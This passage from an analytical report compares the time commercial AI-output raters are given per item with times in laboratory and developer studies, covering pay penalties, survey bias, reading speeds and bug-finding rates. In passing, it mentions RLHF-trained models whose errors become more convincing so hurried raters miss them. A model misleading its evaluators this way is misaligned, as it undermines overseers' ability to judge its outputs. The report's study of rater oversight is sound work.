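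| GlobalLogic through Digitive, for Google | Fact-checking | 5 | Monitored target | One anonymous worker, AWU-CWA and TechEquity | September 2025 |
| Telus | Reviewing a video | 5 | Target, with no pay for extra time | One anonymous worker, AWU-CWA and TechEquity | September 2025 |
| Outlier | Grading essay-length text | 5 on average | Target | One former worker, AWU-CWA and TechEquity | September 2025 |
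| Outlier | Various items | 60 or 120 | Limit, with no pay after expiry | Same former worker, AWU-CWA and TechEquity | September 2025 |
| Unnamed expert platform, for an AI developer | Not described in detail | Not stated, but sharply cut | No pay for items that overran | One worker under a pseudonym, Bianet | 2026 |
| Unnamed platform | Image matching, reviewing AI output, prompts | Not stated | Limit, after which the item went to someone else | First-person account, Salomons | November 2026 |

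The three figures from GlobalLogic range from 5 to 15 minutes after the cut, probably because they cover different tasks. Combining them into a "Gemini rater's time per item" would therefore be wrong, as would treating the table as a steady decline from 30 minutes to 5. The anonymous GlobalLogic rater, Jackson-Artis and Victoria provide better evidence of tightening because each saw the rules change on their own project, though people whose timers got longer would have had less reason to contact a journalist.

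### What happens when time runs out

Suppose a rater earns $15 an hour, the starting rate of one Outlier worker in the AlgorithmWatch report, and has used the full hour allowed for an item but still has one source to check, which would take ten minutes. If pay stops after an hour, checking the source means doing $2.50 worth of unpaid work. If the item expires, the rater also loses the $15 for the first hour.

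Under the first rule, a conscientious rater can keep working unpaid to get an item right. Under the second, an unfinished item disappears at the deadline and never reaches the developer, so raters who are running out of time have a strong reason to submit whatever verdict they have. Outlier pays a lower rate for overtime, which falls between these two rules until the overtime ends.

A cap on paid time can cost raters a lot even when items are short. Telus pays search raters $12 to $14 an hour, according to one of them. A rater on $14 who regularly spends ten minutes on items paid as five minutes effectively earns $7 an hour and can't afford to keep working that carefully.

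Whether raters gain by finishing before the deadline depends on how the vendor calculates pay. If they receive a fixed amount per item, finishing early raises their hourly earnings. If they are paid for the minutes they use, up to a maximum, they lose money by finishing early when no other item is waiting. In the union survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for items, and only 30% of respondents were paid for waiting. Raters who would lose money by finishing early might use the whole allotment even on easy items. Handling times close to the target would then be weak evidence of whether raters needed more time.

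Companies can enforce a time target through scores and access to work, without cutting pay on any single item. Salomons's software counted an overrun as a failure even if the result was good. A Digitive worker recalled that the head of Google's rating projects warned people to reduce their times or lose their jobs, because the vendor hadn't yet secured the project.

Uncertainty makes such threats more effective. Only 14% of surveyed workers found the standards for remaining in good standing completely clear. A rater who doesn't know how many overruns the vendor will tolerate has good reason to stay well below the target. The survey report gives 31% as the share of workers who had been suspended, 88% of them without pay, but describes that share as "nearly a quarter". Its text doesn't give the number of suspensions that resulted from slow work.

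Vendors also check quality. Telus tests its raters weekly with quality-control items, and Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected 97% accuracy from content moderators. These checks discourage raters from approving everything in a hurry, but they work only where the vendor's answer is right. If the vendor treats the majority verdict of other hurried raters as correct, a rater who finds an error the others missed will lose accuracy points.

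GlobalLogic also assigned some items to several raters and held meetings when they disagreed. One participant told the Guardian that the more domineering rater would bully the other into changing their answer. A developer who sees only the final ratings could mistake this for independent agreement.

### Who speaks, and who doesn't

The times in the table are more reliable than the claims about lost accuracy. Workers can see the on-screen timer, so one who reports that it fell from 30 minutes to 15 is unlikely to be mistaken. Whether 15 minutes is enough is a matter of judgment, and workers campaigning for better conditions have reasons to emphasise that it isn't. None of the accounts compares errors in ratings made before and after a cut in the time allowed.

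The union survey has a selection problem. The organisers piloted it with union members, then posted it on major social media platforms and circulated it through worker networks. They stated on the form, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that the results would support efforts "to build worker power". Satisfied workers and those wary of unions had less reason to spend ten minutes on it. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of about 110 people with AETs would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points.

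Some respondents moderated content, wrote technical documents or compared search results, so the responses about AETs are not only about rating chatbot answers. The largest groups worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. There may have been too few people from expert platforms such as Mercor to show a different pattern.

Fraizer quotes Sawyer, the named source for the ten-minute figure, as a supporter of organising at GlobalLogic several months before the Guardian published her account. The Guardian interviews and the union survey are therefore not fully independent confirmation of each other, though this overlap doesn't make the figure wrong. Bansal also interviewed only 10 people from a team that had grown to almost 2,000 before layoffs reduced it to about 1,500.

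Selection can also work in the other direction. Non-disclosure agreements discourage raters from describing their projects, and those who still have work risk losing it by speaking. Raters who couldn't meet the targets may have left before the survey. The form accepted people who had done data work in the previous six months, so it would include raters who left recently but miss those who left earlier.

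The evidence that workers lost pay when they exceeded a time limit is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of minutes. AlgorithmWatch's interviewees on different continents, the former Outlier worker in the union survey and McKinney's complaint all describe this penalty. The accounts differ on details, and AlgorithmWatch notes that not every project had the rule, but Outlier could easily have denied the penalty if it didn't exist.

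### Google's reply

Google told the Guardian that the raters' judgments are among many aggregated data points it uses to measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Tangermann, in *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, reads this as a denial that raters make Google's models sound smart. But Google denied only a direct impact, which leaves room for indirect effects.

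Some of the workers' testimony supports Google. Kirn Gill, a search rater at Telus, compares results from two versions of Google's search algorithm, which is a form of measurement. But Fraizer describes a GlobalLogic rater who rewrote AI responses and drafted instructions used to train Google's products. The same workforce may do both kinds of work. Raters are poorly placed to settle the question, since one told the Guardian they had "no idea where it was going".

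Hurried ratings can cause harm even if Google uses them only for measurement. Suppose one version of a model gives wrong answers 20% of the time and raters catch 70% of them. A new version is wrong 25% of the time, but its errors are more convincing, so raters catch only 40%. The raters will report errors in 14% of the old version's answers and 10% of the new version's, and a developer relying on those figures would release the less accurate version.

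Choosing between two finished versions is still a much weaker pressure than RLHF, so if Google's description is accurate, the GlobalLogic timers are less worrying for training than they first appear. But that description covers only Google's raters. Outlier's workers and the contractors on OpenAI projects rate answers for other developers, and the IBTimes Australia report describes the OpenAI work as part of improving the company's models.

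## Task times published by developers and dataset builders

Developers and research groups sometimes publish how long their raters took per item. The times range from under a minute to nearly two hours, and the longest are far above the 5 to 15 minutes that Google's raters described. Most are reported in a sentence or two of a paper about something else, so they often lack the details needed to compare them.

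### Fifty minutes with a short program

The fifty-minute median from McAleese and colleagues is the most directly relevant to RLHF, because their contractors came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code, consult manuals and decline an item. Code answers in the study's training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines.

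The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, so that it was known which errors a review should find, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that a critic model missed at least once in three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. Contractors then wrote reviews of the altered code, as did ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code. Raters who didn't know who had written a review judged whether it mentioned the bug.

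Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors, even though the selection favoured bugs that are hard for models. McAleese and colleagues expect that some people could beat the models, but they describe their reviewers as representative of the contractors used for ChatGPT.

They give three explanations for the contractors' results, in order of importance:

1. Contractors working without a model's help made fewer comments.
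2. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were simply hard to spot.

The first explanation may partly reflect response bias, since contractors may have left out faults they only suspected. Reviews that claimed more problems were more likely to include the inserted bug, and the models' reviews contained many more trivial complaints and imaginary bugs than the contractors' reviews. Contractors who started from a critic's draft, which they could cut, edit or extend, wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone and made fewer false claims than the critic alone.

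An example from the paper shows that a long review can still miss a bug if the reviewer lacks the relevant knowledge. ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's full path began with that name, but the path to a folder called "/safedir-old" begins the same way, so the function would open files there too. A reviewer who doesn't know about this kind of bug could test ordinary files inside and outside the folder for an hour and see every test pass.

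Such a reviewer's speed-accuracy curve levels off at low accuracy, so extra minutes add little. The contractors could look things up, however, so they could have used the time to learn more if they had known what to look for. They declined only 4% of items, typically because the text wasn't in English or the item was broken. Permission to skip an item seems to offer little protection when raters don't realise that they lack the expertise to check it.

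### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

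Second reviewers therefore found few problems unless they had a hint about where to look. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had complained about. Contractors may also have believed some false complaints. The fifty-minute median applies to the code reviews, so it doesn't show how long the original raters spent before calling an answer flawless.

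The same pool of contractors also took a timed test. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult programming problem, without running any code. Their accuracy fell steeply on harder problems, and critiques from an early critic model did not help significantly. The researchers considered 20 minutes a reasonable limit but didn't test a longer one, so it is unknown how many of the mistakes were due to the limit.

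### Times for other kinds of rating

The shortest published times come from simple judgments. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of individual differences in preference, 21 people judged 100 items in each of two datasets, taking a median of 48 seconds per item in one and 47 in the other. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which evaluates feedback that language models give on fiction, 64 people took a median of 82 seconds per example. They also wrote comments, but these averaged only 57 characters, and anyone who saw no problem could enter "n/a".

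*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for a set of reward models over about nine months. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Even if all 3,000 pairs had taken five minutes, the work would have come to 250 hours a week, or about 13 hours for each of 20 people, so the volume alone didn't force anyone to decide in ten seconds.

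Harder material takes longer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports 419 seconds, about seven minutes, for a plain choice between two long answers to a deliberately challenging question. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* spent 242 hours on roughly 3,000 evaluations, or just under five minutes each.

The longest times come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work. Experts from 44 occupations ranked pieces of finished work, such as documents or spreadsheets, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. A comparison took over an hour on average, and an expert's first grading of a particular task took a mean of 109 minutes. That first grading included getting to know the request and any reference files (one task had 38), so later gradings of the same task were presumably faster.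 The experts also had to justify their rankings in detail.

Even at an hour per item, two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons. Not all of the disagreement is error, since graders also considered style and formatting.

| Source | Item | Time | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | One preference judgment | 47–48 seconds | Median, pauses over 30 seconds removed |
| *Help Me Write a Story* | A story with feedback, plus a very short comment | 82 seconds | Median |
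| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | One pair of answers | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | Shortest and longest times |
| *JudgmentBench* | Legal documents, scored or compared | About 5 minutes | Mean from totals, records over 30 minutes left out |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | Two long answers to a hard question | 7 minutes | Logged time, outliers removed |
| McAleese and colleagues | Critique of a short program | About 50 minutes | Median |
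| Patwardhan and colleagues | First grading of a professional task | 109 minutes | Mean, from monitoring software |

Some datasets come with enough detail about the work to estimate a minimum time. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is a public collection of human feedback whose English-language raters came from Scale AI, the company behind Outlier. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters read a conversation and two possible replies, scored each reply on five scales, explained each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, and then justified their preference in one or two more sentences. They could search the web but not use a chatbot.

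An average item contains about 6,000 characters, or 1,000 words, which take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The written explanations average about 180 words in total, which take another six minutes to compose at 30 words a minute. Reading and writing therefore take ten minutes, excluding any fact-checking. Code takes longer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3*, the companion paper on written feedback, that raters often had to check how code used real software libraries.

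However, a rater's extra care may not improve the finished dataset. Three to five people rated each item, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. They had concluded from early feedback that outliers tended to be mistaken, such as when one person found a fault in a reply that four others called perfect. That may be true on average, but OpenAI's results for "flawless" answers suggest that several people can easily miss the same problem. The filter would then discard the rating from the one person who noticed it.

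### Writing a critique and making a choice

Someone writing a critique has to look for every serious fault, with no obvious sign that the search is complete, whereas someone choosing between two answers can often stop at the first one.

Suppose an answer contains three faults, and the rater is equally likely to come across each remaining fault in any given minute, with an average wait of ten minutes per fault. The first of the three turns up after 10/3, or 3.3 minutes on average. Finding all three takes

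10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 18.3 minutes.

The complete search therefore takes more than five times as long, even before the rater writes anything. A rater who stops at the first fault may also choose wrongly, because the other answer may contain a worse fault.

The published comparisons measure a smaller part of this difference, the time people take to explain a choice. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, people took a mean of about one minute to make a judgment and about five minutes to explain it aloud afterwards. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, 9% longer than those who just chose.

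The paper that reports the second figure suggests that choosing was already hard. Raters had to read both long answers carefully and work out their reasons before deciding, so recording those reasons added little time. If a judgment takes under a minute, raters may have much less reasoning to record, and they have to reconstruct it or go back to the text. Marking a passage is also quicker than describing it aloud, which could explain some of the gap between the two studies.

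Neither comparison asked raters to find hidden bugs, so neither shows how the fifty minutes were split between searching and writing. A developer who needs only a choice could reasonably allow less time, but how much less depends on how much checking the choice requires.

### What a published average leaves out

A median time doesn't show whether raters had a time limit. Fifty minutes could be the median on a project with no limit, or on one that closed every item after an hour. *JudgmentBench* encouraged lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, but they took five minutes on average, so a reader who saw only the guideline would greatly overestimate the time behind each rating. Giving only the average might suggest that a lawyer with a difficult document had to finish in five minutes.

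Breaks can also inflate task times. *PERSONAJUDGE* removed idle pauses longer than 30 seconds, which excludes coffee breaks but could also exclude silent reading if a person didn't scroll or click for half a minute. Dropping the longest records similarly removes some difficult items along with the interrupted ones. *JudgmentBench* left out 56 records, but counting each as 30 minutes would raise its average only from 4.8 to 5.3 minutes.

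Neither McAleese and colleagues nor Patwardhan and colleagues say whether their times include breaks. If they do, a few long breaks would raise the mean of 109 minutes more than the median of 50, but both figures would be too high if most raters were regularly interrupted.

Public records of individual rating times would be more useful than another average. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, an open dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers. Two experts and two crowd workers rated each pair, and the dataset records the time spent on every rating. Because all four people saw the same pair, researchers can compare fast and slow ratings without mistaking a difficult item for a slow rater, though they would still have to separate speed from skill.

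Research projects may also allow more time than bulk production does. OpenAI's critic study needed detailed reviews of programs with deliberately subtle bugs, and its results depended on the quality of those reviews. The reviewers were ordinary ChatGPT contractors, but they may have worked faster on their usual projects. Fifty minutes per rating would be expensive at scale. HelpSteer3 has 40,000 preference items with at least three ratings each, which would take more than 100,000 hours of paid work at that pace.

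The same arithmetic gives companies a reason to shorten reviews outside training. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses GDPval's 109 minutes as the time an expert needs to review a model's work, compared with 404 minutes to do the task alone. Even if the model worked instantly and never had to try again, the expert could finish at most 3.7 times as fast (404/109). Halving the review time would double that ceiling, and the calculation would show no loss of quality because it assumes that reviewers catch every error.

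## Laboratory and commercial times on one scale

Minutes per item are hard to compare because items differ so much in length. A rater with three minutes for a 200-word answer has more time left for checking after reading it than one with ten minutes for a 2,000-word answer. To compare them, one can divide each item's time by the time it takes to read the material once.

### How fast people read

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. He estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most adults between 175 and 300, and fiction at 260 on average. He included studies of reading for comprehension or pleasure but left out studies of proofreading and of studying a text for facts, which are closer to a rater's work.

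Some older tests he describes show how much searching for errors can slow people down. In one, students read paragraphs of about 52 words and marked a word that didn't fit. They averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. On a similar test with easier text, students read about 309 words a minute, so the slowdown probably depends on how well the errors are hidden.

Most of the other adjustments also lower the speed below 238 words a minute. Brysbaert's participants were mainly university students, and in one study students read 248 words a minute while people from the wider community read 218. People also read more slowly in a second language. Long words slow everyone down, and for text averaging 5.4 letters a word his formula predicts 203 words a minute. But raters can skim, and the second of two answers to the same question often repeats much of the first. Because the calculations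 below use 238 words a minute, they probably overstate the time most raters have left for checking.

### A long story in three minutes

Wen and colleagues report that QuALITY's stories are about 5,000 tokens long, while Parrish and colleagues report about 5,000 words. If the tokens are the word fragments that language models process, each worth about three-quarters of a word, the stories have roughly 3,800 words and one reading takes 16 minutes. If the stories have 5,000 words, one reading takes 21 minutes.

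A person can read 714 words in three minutes, or between a seventh and a fifth of the story. Wen's readers also had to read the question, the two options and the model's argument. In one example from the paper, these come to about 200 words and take 50 seconds to read, which leaves 2 minutes and 10 seconds for the story.

Carver, a reading researcher whom Brysbaert discusses, estimated that people scan a text for particular words at 650 words a minute. Even at that speed, a reader would cover only about 1,400 words within the time limit, or 37% of the shorter estimate. People therefore have to search for a relevant passage and decide from the sentences around it. If they search for the wrong word, they may miss the paragraph that answers the question.

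### Two answers in fifteen minutes, or in five

According to the Guardian report that Casilli reprinted, the GlobalLogic rater whose timer fell from 30 minutes to 15 read about 500 words per response, and another rater compared two responses per item. The table combines the two accounts and shows how many minutes remain after reading.

| Time per item | After one response | After two responses | After two responses, at 150 words a minute |
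|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 27.9 | 25.8 | 23.3 |
| 15 minutes | 12.9 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 10 minutes | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| 5 minutes | 2.9 | 0.8 | None (reading takes 6.7) |
| 3 minutes | 0.9 | None (reading takes 4.2) | None |

The calculation assumes that every response has 500 words and that the rater reads each word once, at 238 words a minute except in the last column. It allows no time for reading the prompt, consulting the guidelines or filling in the form. The 15-minute and 30-minute rows come from a rater who described responses of this length. The shorter times come from people who did other work, so those rows show what such targets would mean for 500-word responses and don't describe a known project.

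A hypothetical example shows how the remaining minutes affect a rater's chance of finding an error. Suppose each response makes six factual claims, one claim in the item is wrong, and looking up a claim takes two minutes. If the item has two responses, a rater who checks claims at random has a 45% chance of reaching the wrong one with 15 minutes for the whole item, and a 3% chance with five minutes. If the item has one response, the rater can check all six claims with 15 minutes, and has a 24% chance of reaching the wrong one with five. Raters who start with the most doubtful claim will do better, unless the wrong claim looks as plausible as the rest.

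Asking raters to judge one response instead of two therefore frees a lot of time for checking, but raters might not use all of it that way. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* raises the possibility that raters read carefully because they have to compare two responses.

### Time as a multiple of one reading

The next table puts the laboratory and commercial times on the same scale, assuming a reading speed of 238 words a minute for both. A value of 1 means just enough time to read the text once.

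| Setting | Text counted | One reading | Time allowed or used | Multiple of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Story, 3,800–5,000 words | 16–21 minutes | 1.5 minutes allowed | 0.07–0.09 |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Story, 3,800–5,000 words | 16–21 minutes | 3 minutes allowed | 0.14–0.19 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story, 3,800–5,000 words | 16–21 minutes | 5 minutes allowed per judgment | 0.24–0.31 |
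| Pang and colleagues, untimed | Story, 3,800–5,000 words | 16–21 minutes | 50–60 minutes used for 20 questions | 2.4–3.8 |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Question, options and argument, about 200 words | 0.8 minutes | 3 minutes allowed | 3.6 |
| Khan and colleagues | Transcript, up to 900 words | 3.8 minutes | About 9 minutes used | 2.4 |
| GlobalLogic, 15-minute timer | Two responses, 1,000 words | 4.2 minutes | 15 minutes allowed | 3.6 |
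| GlobalLogic, 15-minute timer | One response, 500 words | 2.1 minutes | 15 minutes allowed | 7.1 |
| Five-minute target, if applied to the same items | Two responses, 1,000 words | 4.2 minutes | 5 minutes allowed | 1.2 |
| Five-minute target, if applied to the same items | One response, 500 words | 2.1 minutes | 5 minutes allowed | 2.4 |

Wen's readers appear twice because the result depends on which text is counted. They had enough time to read the question, options and argument they were judging 3.6 times, the same multiple that the GlobalLogic rater had for two responses. If the story is counted instead, their multiple was about a twentieth of the rater's. The exact match at 3.6 is a coincidence, since it relies on a single example. If the question, options and argument together had between 150 and 300 words, the multiple would range from 4.8 down to 2.4.

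The same three minutes can seem long by one count and short by the other, and which count is more informative depends on where the evidence is. A rater who knows the subject may be able to judge an answer from its text, in which case the answer's length matters more. If the rater has to find the evidence in a long document, the document's length matters more.

Khan's judges had no time limit but used less time per word than the 15-minute timer allows for two responses. They could consult only the transcript, so more time would have helped only with rereading and thinking. A commercial rater with a web browser can always look something up, and could run out of time even with much more time per word.

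At an ordinary speed, a person can read about 190 words in 48 seconds, the median time for a harmlessness judgment in *PERSONAJUDGE*, and about 1,660 words in the seven minutes that raters took to choose between two long answers in the study of text spans. Raters could have read everything at that speed only if the items were shorter than this.

### Ten minutes and fifty minutes with a program

Reading speed is little help in comparing times on code, because people run programs and trace their logic instead of reading from start to finish. Program length allows a rougher comparison. Chandna and colleagues found that Wen's code limited programs to 384 tokens, and the code answers in OpenAI's critic study averaged 300 to 400. Differences in length therefore don't explain why Wen's raters had ten minutes and OpenAI's typically took fifty.

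The work differed more, because Wen's programmers could stop at the first failed test, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to find and describe every serious fault. The ten minutes given to Wen's programmers was also a maximum, while the fifty minutes reported for OpenAI's contractors was a median.

To estimate how much of the gap this explains, suppose a 300-word critique takes ten minutes to write, leaving 40 minutes for the search. Suppose also that the program has three faults, that finding all three takes 40 minutes on average, and that each fault not yet found has the same chance of turning up in any minute. A person searching at that rate would have a 75% chance of finding at least one fault within ten minutes, or 37% if the program had only one such fault.

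On these assumptions, ten minutes is a reasonable allowance for a program with several faults, but not for one with a single subtle bug. The numbers are invented, and the contractors missed many bugs, so the real search may have been slower. No commercial rater has reported a time target for checking code, so it is unclear how long companies allow for an ordinary verdict.

### What the minutes leave out

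Two raters with the same time for the same text may still differ in how well they use it. Wen and colleagues report 150 hours of work by their raters, or a little over three hours for each of the 45 people in the main study. The workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had a median of 29 paid hours a week, and 55% had at least one other job. Fatigue and boredom probably raise error rates in commercial rating, but any estimate of how much would be a guess. Brysbaert describes a study in which readers reported unrelated thoughts after 42% of the sentences in difficult texts and were less likely to answer questions correctly when their minds had wandered. Those readers were taking part in an experiment and had not already spent a week on similar items.

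Repetition also gives commercial raters practice, which should lower their error rates. Workers who did at least 50 items for Parrish and colleagues became about four percentage points more accurate, but they learned immediately after each item whether they had been right. Commercial raters who never learn which errors got through may become faster without becoming more accurate, so any similar benefit for them is conjecture.

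Wen's readers earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for an incorrect one. At the accuracies they achieved, they made $42 to $48 an hour if they went straight from one item to the next, compared with starting wages of $16 or $21 at GlobalLogic. Many commercial raters are paid the same for right and wrong verdicts, at least until a quality check, and some lose pay by taking longer. These incentives directly reward stopping early, so they should make raters check less. That direction is more plausible than most, although nobody has tested it by giving raters the same items under both pay schemes.

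Unpaid time further lowers what slow workers earn per hour. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South in which 7.8 of an average 22.7 working hours a week were unpaid. Someone who earns $15 per paid hour and has the same share of unpaid time averages just under $10 per hour worked. This gives workers a reason to hurry when they are paid per item, but not when the platform pays for every minute worked.

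Experiments also select their raters more strictly than some vendors appear to. Parrish and colleagues accepted 249 of 400 applicants for their main study, mixed easy test items into the work, and barred anyone who did poorly on them. Wen's programmers all knew Python well. In the union survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and one GlobalLogic rater had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics without knowing either subject. This should raise commercial error rates, but some of the added errors would come from lack of knowledge, which more time per item may not fix.

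The answer to a QuALITY question is somewhere in one story, while checking a claim in a chatbot's answer may take several searches and a judgment about which source to trust. That should make commercial errors more common when claims are obscure or disputed. But a web search can confirm a familiar fact in seconds, faster than anyone could search a 5,000-word story. Whether errors are more common in commercial work overall depends on the mix of claims, which companies don't publish.

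Items with a known gold label are also unusual in ways that affect the error rate. QuALITY's question writers aimed for questions that defeat skimming, so a short time limit reduces accuracy more than it would on typical text. This tends to make error rates higher in the laboratory than in commercial work. But about half of the outputs in Wen's study were wrong, so raters had good reason to expect errors. If only one commercial answer in twenty has a serious fault, raters may stop looking for faults, which would tend to make the false positive rate higher in commercial work than in the laboratory. How strongly this affects people who rate AI outputs is conjecture.

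### Three readings of the evidence

One reading is that the laboratory limits are realistic. Google's contractors had deadlines as short as three minutes, the same limit as Wen's readers. Per word of model output, Wen's readers had about as long as the GlobalLogic rater with 15 minutes. Both could check only some of what they read, so they had to rely partly on how convincing it sounded. If this reading is right, the rise in accepted errors after RLHF is a fair warning about hurried annotation, even though the researchers didn't base their time limits on commercial practice.

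This reading is flawed because it compares times for different kinds of work. Three minutes was only the shortest deadline for the Bard raters, and Google didn't ask them for a rigorous check. The ten minutes of GlobalLogic's named rater covered rating and moderating text, which has little in common with testing a program. A study could match the commercial times exactly and still misrepresent the work if it gave raters the wrong kind of item.

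Others could argue that the laboratory limits exaggerate the time pressure on commercial raters. Wen's readers had less than a fifth of the time needed to read the story, while a rater with 15 minutes can read two 500-word responses and spend another 11 minutes checking them. OpenAI's contractors typically spent 50 minutes on a critique, and its professional experts took far longer to grade a finished piece of work. The laboratory questions were also unusually hard to answer by skimming. On this view, the experiments show what happens when raters can't check an answer, but many commercial raters have time to do so.

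But 11 minutes is plenty of time only if the evidence is short. If each of two responses cites three sources, the rater has 110 seconds per source, which is within the range of 60 to 120 seconds that Parrish and colleagues tried in their pilots. If those sources are as long as a QuALITY story, the rater can't read them in that time, just as the Mechanical Turk workers couldn't. The longest published times also come from projects that required detailed written explanations, so they may not be typical of routine ratings.

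Commercial raters may instead be under more pressure than the limits suggest. A five-minute target leaves less than a minute after reading two 500-word responses, and no time if the rater reads at the speed of the old error-finding tests. Laboratory raters were rested, screened and paid for being right, whereas commercial raters may be in the sixth hour of a shift, judging an unfamiliar subject, with their pay about to stop. Most of these differences should increase errors, and they could reinforce one another. For example, a tired rater reads more slowly and so has even less time for checking.

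However, Wen's readers were already close to guessing, so worse conditions couldn't make people much less accurate on those items. The false positive rate could still rise if raters approved everything, but quality checks and having to choose between two answers discourage that. Many commercial items are also easy enough to judge in a minute, which leaves more time for hard ones if a five-minute target is a true average. None of the workers' accounts includes an error rate, so the claim that commercial raters miss more errors than laboratory raters remains an inference from working conditions.

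### How the answer varies by task and firm

The understated reading fits best where raters must judge long material under a short time target. The Telus rater had five minutes per video, and some videos ran up to three hours. At normal speed, the rater could watch less than 3% of the longest ones, a smaller share than even the 90-second workers could read of their story. Outlier's five-minute average for essay-length text could also be too short, because a 1,500-word essay takes more than six minutes to read.

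Fifteen minutes is seven times as long as it takes to read a 500-word answer once, so the laboratory limits probably exaggerate the time pressure of rating a single answer of that length on a familiar subject. They exaggerate it even more for the professional work in GDPval, where a first grading took 109 minutes on average. For a rater with two answers and several long sources, the three-minute reading task may be a reasonable model of what happens when they try to verify a citation.

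Knowing which company employs the raters is not enough to tell which of these cases applies. Reported times for GlobalLogic's raters alone ranged from 5 to 30 minutes. On the project where the time limit was shortened, a rater could have read two 500-word responses 7.1 times within the original limit, but only 3.6 times within the limit in place about six months later. An experiment that copied the original limit would have given its participants twice as long as the raters had by then.
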